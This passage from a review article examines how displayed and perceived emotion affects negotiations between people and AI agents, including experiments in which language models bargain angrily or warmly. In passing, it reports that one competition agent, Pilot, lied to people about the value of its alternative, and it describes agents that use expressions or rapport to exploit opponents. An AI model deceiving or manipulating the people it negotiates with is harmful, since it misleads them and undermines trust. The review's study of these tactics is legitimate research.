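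The evidence on cooperation is clearer in a larger experiment, *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018). In it, 281 people each met 18 opponents, and were told that half were people and half were computer programs. The software made each participant's choices in the first two rounds so that everyone saw the important expressions, and the participant chose only in the third. People cooperated most after cooperative displays, less after neutral ones and least after competitive ones. They cooperated less with programs than with people, though they still responded to the programs' expressions. After competitive displays, they cooperated equally little with both. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) also reports that people cooperated less with machines by default, and that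 emotional displays could override this bias.

People who know they face a machine still seem to use its expressions to judge whether it will cooperate, but the evidence that its anger can make them concede is much weaker. One possible explanation is that anger works partly as a threat to walk away, and people may find it harder to believe that a program would give up a deal out of annoyance than that it follows a cooperative rule.

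More recent experiments compare human and AI opponents without varying the opponent's emotion. Jahan and Mell (2025, *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*) had people divide antiques and other items with a scripted opponent described as either a human or an AI. Among the 82 people they analysed, the description made no significant difference to scores or to how often participants lied. Those who thought they faced a human reported slightly more emotional engagement (3.38 against 2.96), but the difference was barely significant.

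Participants could also choose whether to share their facial expressions by webcam. Of those who refused, 39% lied, compared with 17% of those who agreed, and those who refused scored higher. People who already planned to lie may have chosen to keep the camera off. If so, an agent that reads faces would often be unable to see the opponents most likely to lie.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in Osaka in which people divided 100 points with either another person or an agent based on GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and the points lost value with each delay. In a further condition, the AI's earnings could go to another participant.

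In the Osaka experiment, people offered more to human opponents than to the AI, but they were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either. They became more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI when its earnings might benefit someone else. This could affect how people respond to emotional signals, because commercial bargaining agents usually act for someone. Walmart, for instance, uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers. A supplier might dismiss a chatbot's anger as an act, or might take it as a sign of how much Walmart will concede. The experiment did not test this, since it did not vary the agent's emotion.

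Fu and colleagues note that few experiments have examined people bargaining with language model agents. Even fewer also vary the agent's emotion. The studies of displays described above used pre-programmed agents with a small set of faces or sentences. A language model can give reasons for the anger it displays at an offer and adapt its complaint to what the other person has just said. That could make its anger more informative, or make people more suspicious of it.

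### Pilot, an agent that saved its anger for last

Designers have already used these findings. In 2020 an agent called Pilot won the human-agent league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which each agent negotiates three times in a row with the same person. Chawla and Lucas (2020) explain in *Pilot* that they gave their agent moderate expressions in the first two negotiations to maintain a good relationship. In the third, they had it display anger over rejected offers in the hope of getting a better deal. They cited the 2011 experiment to justify this.

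The timing makes sense because Pilot had no fourth negotiation to protect. De Melo's group had warned in 2011 that constant anger might be tempting only if an agent never met the same person again. But the cited experiment found that anger had a significant advantage only over happiness, whereas Pilot's alternative was a moderate expression.

The win cannot show whether the anger helped, because Pilot differed from a basic agent in many other ways. It pressed people to reveal their preferences before it made an offer, proposed complete deals to save time, and waited to ask for a favour until it knew enough to ask for something valuable. Its messages encouraged people to think about joint gains. When someone asked about its best alternative to a deal, it lied and inflated the value by half. This could have made it look like a tough bargainer even without the anger.

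Even a better result in the third negotiation would not show that Pilot's anger caused it. Pilot's opening offers favoured itself more as the series went on, so its anger coincided with tougher demands. It had also had two earlier negotiations in which to build a friendly relationship with the person. Chawla and Lucas report no comparison with a version of Pilot that stayed calm. To measure the anger's effect, they would have to assign people at random to the angry or the calm version and keep every offer and message policy the same.

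## Can a program work out what an opponent's emotion means?

Most of the agents described so far displayed emotion but ignored their opponents' displays. An agent that could read anger or warmth might learn its opponent's limits. Language models have made it much easier to recognise emotion in text. Researchers have mostly relied on appraisal theory to infer what that emotion implies about an opponent's aims or next move, and several have expressed the theory mathematically.

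### From an event to an emotion

In appraisal theory, a person appraises an event, feels an emotion as a result, and shows some, all or none of that emotion. A program that follows these steps in order can predict how an opponent will react to an offer. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) treats this as one of several kinds of reasoning about emotion. Another is inferring someone's other mental states from their emotion, which a bargainer has to do when interpreting an opponent's display.

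In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a program that runs the steps forwards for "Split or Steal", a game from a British television show. Two players talk, then each secretly chooses to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

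Suppose Arthur and Bella play for $100,000, and Arthur splits while Bella steals. The program begins with what Arthur's choice reveals about him. It assumes that he tends to pick the action with the higher expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is roughly:

*a* × (money he wins) − *b* × (how much more he wins than Bella) − *c* × (how much less he wins than Bella)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* differ from person to person. Since Arthur split, he probably cares less about money than a player who steals, and is more reluctant to take more than his share. He probably also expected Bella to split. Houlihan and colleagues added weights for what Arthur wants the audience to think of him.

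The program then compares the result with these wants and expectations. Arthur won nothing when he had expected about half, he would have had $50,000 if Bella had split, and he ended up $100,000 behind her. The program converts these comparisons, called appraisals, into predicted levels of 20 emotions, using weights it learned from the predictions of 554 people. It predicts that Arthur feels more envy and less regret than if he had stolen too.

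To test the program, Houlihan and colleagues had another 1,512 people predict the emotions of 20 players, each introduced with a photograph and a line about their work. The program's predictions agreed closely with theirs, scoring 0.854 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell to 0.762 when the researchers stopped the program from inferring anything from the player's choice, and to 0.663 when they let it reason only about money. The money-only version largely failed to capture envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. An agent that assumes its opponent cares only about price would probably misread an opponent who is upset about unfairness.

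These scores show how well the program imitates people's predictions, which can be wrong. Houlihan and colleagues did not measure what the players actually felt. The program also predicts only the emotion, not whether Arthur would let his envy show on television. A bargaining agent needs both predictions because it sees only what its opponent displays.

### From a display back to the person

Reverse appraisal runs the other way. The agent sees a display and wants to know what kind of opponent would have produced it. Bayes' rule gives a method:

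P(type | display, event) ∝ P(type) × P(display | type, event)

The type might be "cooperative" or "competitive". P(type) is the prior, the agent's estimate before it sees the display. The last term is the probability that an opponent of this type would show this display after this event, and a forward model like Houlihan's could help supply it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent multiplies the terms for each type and divides the result by the total for all types.

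Suppose an agent has taken its opponent's moves into account and estimates a 0.5 probability that the opponent is cooperative. It then sees the opponent smile. After exploiting the agent, a cooperative opponent would smile with probability 0.1 and a competitive one with probability 0.8. After mutual cooperation, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

| What happened before the smile | Product for "cooperative" | Product for "competitive" | New probability that the opponent is cooperative |
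|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent exploited the agent | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.05 ÷ 0.45 = 0.11 |
| Both cooperated | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 |

A smile can raise or lower the estimate depending on the outcome it follows, so an agent that counted every smile as friendly would misread a gloating opponent. The agent can also carry its estimate forward. If a smile after mutual cooperation had raised the estimate to 0.80, a smile after the opponent exploited the agent would lower it to 0.33, even before the agent counted the exploitation itself as evidence.

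How much the program learns from a smile depends on how differently the two types behave, and a competitive opponent can choose to behave like a cooperative one. If it also smiled after mutual cooperation with probability 0.8, both products would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the estimate would stay at 0.5.

The probabilities in this example are invented. In 2012, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues estimated related probabilities from people's judgements in *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making*. In their study, 405 people imagined the first round of a prisoner's dilemma with an animated agent, watched its reaction on video, and then judged how the agent saw the outcome and how likely it was to cooperate next.

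After mutual cooperation, the estimated probability that people expected further cooperation was 0.719 if the agent smiled and 0.235 if its face stayed blank. After the agent had exploited them, it was 0.670 if the agent looked guilty, 0.254 if its face stayed blank and 0.182 if it smiled. After exploitation, the smile made much less difference than it does in the worked example, which was also the case in the experiments with Ethan.

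People's inferences about appraisals only partly followed the theory. They usually thought that a smiling agent liked the outcome (probability 0.970) and that an angry one blamed them for it (0.824). But they were slightly more likely to think that a sad agent blamed itself than that a guilty-looking one did (0.730 against 0.678). They also seldom thought that an angry agent could deal with the situation (0.324), although in appraisal theory a sense of control is part of what makes people angry instead of sad. A designer who relied on the textbook definition of anger would therefore overestimate how powerful an angry agent looks.

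Given only the outcome, De Melo and colleagues' program always predicted defection and matched 62% of people's judgements. Given the agent's display as well, it matched 70%. Adding the appraisals as an intermediate step did not change that figure, but it helped with unfamiliar displays. The researchers trained the program on faces and then tested it on typed reactions such as "I do NOT like this outcome and I blame YOU for it". It matched 67% of people's judgements with the appraisals and 57% without them. An agent could thus apply some of what it had learned from faces to text.

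All these percentages measure agreement with people's guesses. The agent in the videos had no intentions, so no guess could be right or wrong. A program trained this way might help choose a display that people will take as cooperative, but it could be much worse at detecting whether a real opponent will cooperate.

Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, replaced the two types with a continuous range. They described each opponent by an angle θ, which sets how much the opponent cares about its own payoff and the other player's:

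utility = cos θ × (own payoff) + sin θ × (other's payoff)

At 0° an opponent cares only about itself, and at 45° it cares equally about itself and the other player. After each round, the program updates its estimate of the opponent's angle from the opponent's move and emotional display. It assumes that the more an opponent with a given angle values the outcome, the more likely it is to show joy and the less likely it is to show regret or anger.

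In one game, the program's initial estimate of an opponent was unfavourable, centred on 0°. Two rounds of mutual cooperation, each followed by joy, moved the estimate towards 45°. The participant then exploited the opponent, who looked angry, and the estimate fell a little. In the next round the opponent defected but showed regret, and the estimate recovered. After 20 rounds it was 41°, with a 0.686 probability that the opponent would cooperate.

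Terada and colleagues compared the program with 711 people who had played such games against scripted opponents. Its estimates correlated at 0.36 with the reputations people gave their opponents and at 0.42 with how much they expected cooperation in the final round, so it accounted for about 13% and 18% of the variation in people's answers. Terada and colleagues do not report how a version without emotions would have done. Both the program and the people expected more cooperation from generous opponents than from extortionate ones, so the opponents' moves may account for much of the agreement.

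The program also treats displays as honest. When an extortionate opponent smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, the program rated it as more prosocial despite its strategy. People may be harder to fool, since de Melo and Terada found in 2020 that such displays did not significantly increase cooperation with an extortionist. An agent built for adversaries would need to consider another type of opponent that exploits people and fakes regret.

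The agent would also need to infer different things about an opponent. In a price negotiation, the types would be possible reservation values, and the agent would need to know how likely a buyer with a limit of $430 or $450 is to complain about a price of $500. If buyers complain equally often whatever their limits, the agent can't learn anything about a buyer's limit from a complaint.

### Recognising emotion in a written dispute

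All of these programs received the emotion as a ready-made label, such as "joy" or "guilt", which a person typing in a chat window does not supply. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* tried three ways of recognising emotion in the CaSiNo camping negotiations. The first and simplest was to count emoticons, which appeared in about 15% of messages. Nearly 80% of the messages with emoticons used the happy one, but people sometimes attached it to a strict offer. The second was to look for words from lists of emotional words, and nearly 60% of messages contained at least one. The third was to use a version of Google's T5 language model that other developers had trained to classify emotions in Twitter posts.

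That version of T5 scored 93% on its own test data, but it did badly on disputes. In the KODIS quarrels over the basketball jersey, it labelled the sentence "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy. It classified each message in isolation and could not label any as neutral.

Rakshit and colleagues compared T5 with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 2,025 KODIS disputes, all role-played by people. They gave GPT-4o the earlier messages in the conversation and some examples they had labelled themselves. They replaced T5's category of love with compassion and added a neutral category. For each message, GPT-4o divided a total weight of 1 among the emotions, so a message could be scored as part anger and part fear.

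GPT-4o's anger scores correlated at 0.544 with the frustration participants reported afterwards, compared with 0.294 for T5's. For fear, the correlations were 0.360 and 0.026. The researchers also asked people to label 100 messages, and GPT-4o and three other language models generally matched their labels better than T5 did. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

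Rakshit and colleagues then tested how much of people's satisfaction the labels accounted for. They averaged each emotion over the conversation and related the averages to participants' feelings about the result, the fairness of the process, the relationship and themselves. In a subset of 406 disputes, T5's labels explained on average 11.2% of the variance in these feelings, and GPT-4o's explained 26.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing the model, since GPT-4o's labels explained 25.0% without the new categories or the earlier messages.

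The labels were most informative about buyers, explaining almost half the variance in how they felt about the process and the relationship. Rakshit and colleagues put the figure for earlier work on deal-making at about 5%. Better software accounts for only part of that difference, since T5 also did better on the disputes.

Hale and colleagues also tested whether the relationship holds for new people, by fitting it on half the disputes between Americans and applying it to other pairs. It explained 23.6% of the variance for other Americans, 13.7% for pairs of Mexicans and only 4.7% for pairs of South Africans. GPT-4o may misjudge how South Africans express emotion, or the same emotions may affect their satisfaction differently. In either case, an agent that learned from Americans could misjudge how a South African opponent feels about the negotiation.

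### Anger, compassion and impasse

Rakshit and colleagues also used the labels to track emotion from turn to turn. On average, buyers began angrier than sellers whether or not the pair later settled. Disputes that ended in impasse diverged from those that ended in agreement almost immediately after the opening exchange. In the impasses, sellers answered anger with anger, and buyers became angrier still. Sellers who later settled stayed calmer, and their buyers' anger faded. These sellers also showed more compassion at the start, which their buyers tended to return.

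One dispute that ended without a deal began with an offer of a partial refund. The seller apologised but wanted an apology in return. The buyer refused, and the two argued over whether the listing had named Kobe Bryant. The seller accused the buyer of lying and threatened to update the bad review. The buyer threatened to go to the Attorney General, and the seller walked away. They had agreed early on that each would remove a review if the other did, but that agreement was lost when the talks failed.

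These data cannot show that a calm, compassionate seller prevents an impasse, because nobody assigned sellers to be calm or angry. Participants chose their own priorities by dividing 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and an apology. If a buyer mainly wanted a refund and the seller mainly wanted a bad review removed, both could get what they wanted. They would have had less reason to get angry and an easier deal to make, even if the seller's compassion had no effect.

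Anger may also be a result of a failing negotiation. A seller who realises that the buyer will never accept a partial refund might stop being polite. A seller who writes "I'm so sorry, I'll refund you" shows compassion and makes a concession in the same message. The buyer may settle because of the refund, but an analysis based on emotion labels would attribute the settlement to the compassion.

Even if the pattern is causal, an agent would have trouble using it to spot failing talks. The quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration had an impasse rate of 33%, against 19% overall. If an agent could identify that quarter during the talks and warn about those disputes, two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms. It would also miss more than half of all impasses, since that quarter contains only about 43% of them (0.25 × 0.33 ÷ 0.19). A real agent would probably do worse, because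 participants reported their frustration after the dispute ended.

To find out whether compassion helps, researchers would have to vary it at random, for example by having software make some sellers' opening messages sound more compassionate without changing the offers. A message can be sympathetic without conceding anything, as when one of the KODIS sellers wrote "Oh, I'm sorry to hear that" and then asked which shirt had arrived. The researchers would need to compare the terms of the agreements as well as the number of impasses, because compassionate sellers might settle more often only by giving more away. They could test a mediator similarly, by having it step in during a random half of the disputes it flags as likely to fail. Simulating the disputes with language models would be cheaper but would show how the models react instead of how people do.

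Rakshit and colleagues describe earlier work on mediation in which a language model chose to intervene more often in disputes that ended in impasse or involved a lot of frustration. Online workers rated its interventions more highly than those written by novices. These results suggest that the model could recognise trouble and write a sensible response, but they do not show that the response would have led to a settlement.

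### Reading faces as the talks go on

An agent with a camera can watch its opponent's face as well as read messages. In 2017, *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, by Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch, used video of pairs of people playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to predict their moves. The players could see each other but not speak. The researchers had usable video of 296 players. Software measured six facial movements, such as raised cheeks and pressed lips, in the six seconds after the players learned each result. The program then used one player's facial movements to predict what the other player would do next.

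Faces improved the program's predictions very little overall. The program was right 74.4% of the time when it knew both the earlier moves and the faces, and 74.2% when it knew only the moves. With faces alone it was right 58.1% of the time, less than the 60.1% it would have achieved by always predicting cooperation. Faces helped somewhat more after at least one player had defected, and slightly hurt the predictions after mutual cooperation, when there is less uncertainty to resolve.

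The meaning of a smile again depended on what had just happened. If a player smiled after being exploited, the opponent was more likely to return to cooperation, perhaps because the smile seemed forgiving. A player who had just exploited the opponent did better not to smile. Hoegen and colleagues also found few conventional angry faces. Players more often pressed their lips together or gave other subtle signs, so a program trained on actors' scowls could miss a real opponent's irritation.

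The researchers used the program to plan a sequence of moves and expressions that would win the most points. The best plan scored 70 out of 100 with a neutral face. Well-chosen expressions raised the score to 90, because the simulated opponent kept cooperating while the planner repeatedly exploited it. That opponent was the prediction program itself, and the researchers warned that a real person would probably change strategy.

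Some people frown when angry and others when concentrating, so a program that treats every frown as anger may concede for no reason. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* tested a robot that adjusted to one person's expressions as it negotiated. At a university in Türkiye, 66 students each negotiated twice with the robot about a shared holiday. The robot used a fixed face-reading program in one negotiation and, in the other, a program that had been trained on the student's face for six minutes and kept learning.

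Both programs estimated the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity) of the student's emotion. The robot compared each estimate with the previous one. If it classified the change as positive, it tended to hold its position, and if negative, it tended to concede to avoid an impasse. It gave the student's facial expression less weight as the deadline approached, and when the student's offers had not been responding to the robot's.

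Students made concessions in 37.4% of their moves when the robot used the learning program, compared with 28.1% when it used the fixed program. The robot scored 0.75 out of 1 with the learning program and 0.73 with the fixed one. Both differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes (p = .040 for each). The students' own scores did not differ significantly between the two programs. Students rated the robot as more attentive to their emotions when it used the learning program (3.44 versus 3.09 out of 5).

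The study does not show that the robot understood people better. The researchers had no independent record of what the students felt or what their expressions meant. The learning program was trained on labels from the fixed program it was supposed to improve on. Its estimates of arousal were higher and more varied, but its estimates of valence, which separates pleasure from distress, did not differ significantly.

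The robot's rule could also mistake anger for a positive reaction. It added the change in valence to the change in arousal and treated a total of zero or more as positive. If an angry student's arousal rose by 0.5 while valence fell by 0.3, the total would be +0.2, and the rule would push the robot towards holding firm. The learning program's stronger arousal signals might therefore have changed how the robot bargained without improving how well it read emotions. The robot conceded in 38.9% of its moves with either program, but the size or timing of its concessions could have differed.

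The researchers also tested whether the robot scored higher because students conceded more, and found an indirect effect of almost exactly zero, with wide uncertainty. In each student's first negotiation alone, the advantages in score and concessions were smaller and could have been due to chance. To tell whether one program read the expressions better or only bargained differently, the researchers would need to ask students or independent observers what the expressions meant, and check which program's interpretations were closer to those answers.

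## What happens when language models bargain in a fixed emotional manner?

An emotion-conditioned agent, such as those Luca and colleagues tested, is told to maintain one emotion throughout a negotiation. It is cruder than an agent that changes its emotion from turn to turn, but researchers can run it hundreds of thousands of times and compare emotions.

Early evidence that an agent's manner could affect bargaining came from NegotiationArena, a test bed in which language models divide money, trade resources and haggle over prices. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues reported that a model pretending to be desperate improved its payoff by about 20% against an ordinary version of GPT-4. The pleading may have led GPT-4 to concede more, but a model told to act desperate might also make different offers, and those alone could explain the gain. Later experiments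 are much larger but share this ambiguity.

### Angry buyers who would not buy

Luca and colleagues gave the buyer and the seller one of six conditions each: anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral (no emotional instruction). They tested all 36 pairs of conditions with 350 products, two buyer budgets, three repetitions and five language models, which comes to 378,000 negotiations if every run finished. The buyer and seller always ran on the same model.

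The buyer opened with a price. In each round the seller then named a price, and the buyer accepted it, rejected it for good or made a counter-offer. Only the buyer could end the talks early, by accepting or rejecting a price. If it did neither, the talks stopped at a maximum number of rounds and counted as a deadlock.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Rejection | Deadlock | Average discount in completed deals |
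|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% |
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0.0% |

In all five models, angry buyers almost never bought anything. Deal rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.88% when the buyer was angry and from 24.1% to 34.5% when it was happy.

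Fearful buyers got the largest average discount. That average gives each model equal weight, including DeepSeek-R1, which closed only about 14 deals as a fearful buyer, at an average discount of 23.7%. Without it, the average for fearful buyers falls to 15.8%, which is still the highest. But fearful buyers accepted hardly any offers, and may simply have turned down all but the best. If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, happy buyers did best, saving about 2.9% of the retail price per negotiation (0.289 × 0.101), compared with 1.3% for neutral buyers and 0.6% for fearful ones.

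The price figures for angry buyers are hard to interpret. These buyers apparently paid the full retail price in their few deals, yet the sellers' reported markup was only 2.2%, compared with 18.9% on the discounted deals with happy buyers.

### Deals that could not happen

In half of these negotiations, walking away was the right choice for the buyer because no price could satisfy both sides. The buyer's budget was 80% of the seller's cost, and the seller was instructed not to sell below cost. For a bicycle that cost the seller $400 and retailed for $500, the buyer could pay at most $320. In the other half, the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price, or $600 for the same bicycle.

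Luca and colleagues do not report results separately for the two budgets, but their totals show that anger also prevented possible deals. Angry buyers rejected the deal in 87% of negotiations, while a deal was impossible in only 50%. They must therefore have rejected at least 74% of the deals that were possible, even though they could have afforded the full retail price in those negotiations.

The neutral agents weren't good bargainers either. They closed about 15% of all negotiations, and so at most 31% of those where a deal was possible. A happy manner may have helped mainly because the agents were otherwise too reluctant to accept offers. A more capable agent that already took acceptable offers would gain less from it.

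Another problem is that the anger prompt not only named the emotion but also included bargaining advice suited to a seller: "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value." The fear instruction is about protecting margins, and the happiness instruction also mentions them. The paper prints no separate version for buyers. A buyer given the anger prompt might have become stubborn because of the advice, or because the advice made no sense for its role.

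To check whether the advice was stopping angry buyers from agreeing, the researchers repeated the experiment with only the emotion's name. Angry buyers closed about 0.41% of deals and happy buyers about 28.9%, almost exactly as before. The word "anger" was therefore enough to stop buyers from agreeing, presumably because the models had learned from human writing that angry customers walk out.

The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary for reasons other than emotion. When neither side had an emotion, the prompts in the two experiments should have been identical, but the deal rate was 16.4% in one and 18.7% in the other. A two-point difference between emotions may therefore mean little, though the gap between angry and happy buyers is far larger.

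Some rejections may have been classification errors. After every message from the buyer, GPT-4o-mini classified the buyer as accepting, rejecting or continuing to bargain. If it misclassified a counteroffer such as "That's ridiculous, I'll give you $300" as a final refusal, the talks ended there. An appendix reports that human annotators agreed with these classifications between 72% and 86% of the time, although the main text gives much the same range for agreement about which emotion the messages conveyed. Agreement was about as high for anger as for the other emotions, but the software could have made the same number of errors in each condition and still have produced more false rejections when the buyer sounded angry.

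### Did sellers give way to anger?

Sellers appeared to concede fastest to angry buyers, which would fit the experiments on people. In each round, sellers cut the price by an average of 12.7% of the retail price when the buyer was angry, 6.3% when neutral and 4.5% when happy. But angry buyers rejected the lower prices too, so they gained nothing from the concessions.

These rates exaggerate the difference. Negotiations with angry buyers lasted about 6 turns on average, compared with nearly 14 for happy buyers. If sellers make their biggest cuts early, a short negotiation will show a higher rate whatever the buyer's mood. Multiplying each rate by the average number of turns suggests that sellers cut their prices only about a quarter more in total for angry buyers than for happy ones, rather than almost three times as much.

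The concession rates also depend mostly on concessions on houses. The products ranged from a $6 grocery item to a $12.5 million property, and the researchers meant to adjust for this by dividing each concession by the product's price. But for every model, the average dollar concession divided by the adjusted rate is about $1.5 million, so they seem to have used one average price for all products instead. A $100,000 cut on a house would then outweigh all the discounts on groceries and office supplies combined.

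Another result casts doubt on the concession measure. Angry sellers conceded at 11.8% per round, nearly twice the rate of neutral sellers, although they were instructed to resist discounts. Yet buyers who closed deals with angry sellers got an average discount of 7.8%, compared with 16.0% from neutral sellers.

All five models were old by late 2026: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer model told to act angry might complain about a good offer and then take it. The experiment is good evidence that a one-word instruction can ruin a weak agent's bargaining, but much weaker evidence about how anger would affect a strong agent's.

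### Warm agents in a competition

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) examined the conciliatory side of this question in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, which reports a competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then set the agents against each other. The 278 participants included many experienced negotiators, and their agents completed 180,098 negotiations, all on GPT-4o-mini.

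In the first round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent bargained with every other. The table and chair negotiations were only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The contracts covered several issues, and both sides could gain by conceding the ones that mattered less to them.

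The researchers let the participants choose which manner to use, then used another model, GPT-4.5, to score how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance, each from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and trying to understand the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm or forceful and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

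Warm agents reached more deals in all four exercises. In the final, an agent with a 65% chance of a deal would have had roughly a 75% chance with 50 more points of warmth. The table below uses the published estimates to show the other outcomes predicted for an agent with 50 more points of warmth or dominance.

| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, completed deals only |
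|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | +$0.50 (not significant) |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | +10 points (not significant) |

Warm agents generally got worse terms when they made a deal, but they made so many more deals that they came out ahead. Dominant agents got better terms in two of the four exercises. Dominance had no significant effect on whether agents reached a deal.

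The value of warmth thus depends on how much an agent loses by failing to reach a deal. Agents that reached no agreement over a contract received 500 points, while those that did averaged more than 2,000. An agent with an outside option nearly as good as the deal would gain less from avoiding an impasse and might prefer the better terms that a colder manner brings. The exercises also left room for agreement, whereas half of the negotiations in the experiment by Luca and colleagues had none. An agent that agrees to everything would therefore look better in the competition than it deserved.

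Vaccaro and colleagues also report that warm agents created more value for the two sides combined, but almost entirely because they reached more deals. In the employment negotiation, a deal was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined, with most deals within about 90 points of that figure, while failing to agree was worth 1,000. Among completed deals, warmth made no significant difference to the total in either contract, and dominance reduced it very slightly. The competition therefore gives little evidence that warmth helps agents find better trades.

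Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned. An effect that small can still benefit a company that negotiates thousands of contracts, but it would be almost impossible to notice in any one negotiation.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a negotiating agent called The Art of the Deal, whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to win much for itself. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals, earning value for itself and leaving a good impression. Its success may have come as much from listening for useful information as from its kind tone.

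MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many participants had expected ruthlessness to win. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, for the final. That was probably a mistake, but the competition can't prove it because people chose their own prompts. Those who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones, or given better advice about when to accept an offer.

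### Setting warmth and dominance by design

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the traits instead of letting participants choose them. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes doing this with AI agents whose warmth and dominance can be adjusted separately. A researcher might set both traits to 50 out of 100, then raise warmth in small steps while holding dominance constant. With agents on both sides, the researcher could test every combination against every other, and could also vary the outside options and the number of issues. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

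The method could help explain why studies of people disagree. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which a warm manner led to worse prices, and another in which strategic displays of positive emotion made people more likely to close deals and win concessions. In the competition, warmth brought more deals but worse terms, so studies may only seem to contradict each other because they measure different outcomes. Some levels of warmth might also help while others hurt, which comparing only warm with cold would miss.

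Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that moving an agent's dial from 60 to 70 may change its behaviour more or less than moving it from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may produce different behaviour in another model. Researchers would have to measure how warm each agent sounded rather than rely on the settings.

Vaccaro and Curhan consider it an advantage that an AI agent is less affected than a person by how its counterpart behaves. An agent can stay warm when the other side is hostile, and it carries no resentment into the next negotiation. This is ideal for an experimenter who wants one side to send a steady emotional signal, but the other side must also be able to respond to that signal. If both agents keep to their assigned manner whatever they read, the experimenter will learn which instructions work well together but little about how one side's emotion affects the other.

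### Anger that nobody asked for

Models can also produce angry messages without being told to. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had four models act out the KODIS dispute over the basketball jersey. They ran 250 conversations with each model and compared them with 248 conversations between people. The prompts did not assign an emotion, but they gave each model the story, a set of priorities and a personality, which was described with adjectives and matched to the range found among the human participants.

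A separate program scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the scores over each conversation.

| Who was arguing | Mean anger | Conversations that ended in a walkout |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% |

All four models showed much more anger than people did, and their anger varied less between conversations. Some human pairs stayed calm and others became very angry, while the models tended towards the same moderately heated quarrel. GPT-4.1 came closest to people in both respects.

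Claude was the angriest in one experiment and never walked out, but in the negotiations Luca and colleagues ran, an older version of Claude told to be angry closed only 0.21% of deals as a buyer. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that angry language does not by itself make a model give up. It may matter whether the model treats anger as a role it must play or as a way to get a complaint resolved.

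The scores probably overstate the difference between models and people. In one of Claude's conversations, the buyer wrote "I appreciate you offering to remove your review" before insisting on an apology, and the program scored the message at 0.87. It gave 0.83 to another message that acknowledged both sides' hurt and proposed a trade. Most readers would call these messages firm. The program may be picking up words such as "terrible" or the mention of a grievance. Models tend to restate the whole grievance in every message, whereas people typing in a chat window are more likely to write "no" or "fine".

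Even so, the result is a reason for caution when testing emotional agents on simulated people. An agent that learned to calm Claude would have practised on an opponent that was always angry and never left. A simulation can also reproduce people's tactics without reproducing their emotions. Claude was the least like people in its anger but the most like them in its mix of proposals, threats and appeals to the rules.

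### Did one agent influence the other?

Van Kleef's scripted buyers differed only in the emotion they displayed, but emotion-conditioned agents write their own offers and decide when to leave. When a buyer told to be angry rejects 87% of its negotiations, the instruction has clearly changed the buyer's behaviour, but it may not have affected the seller.

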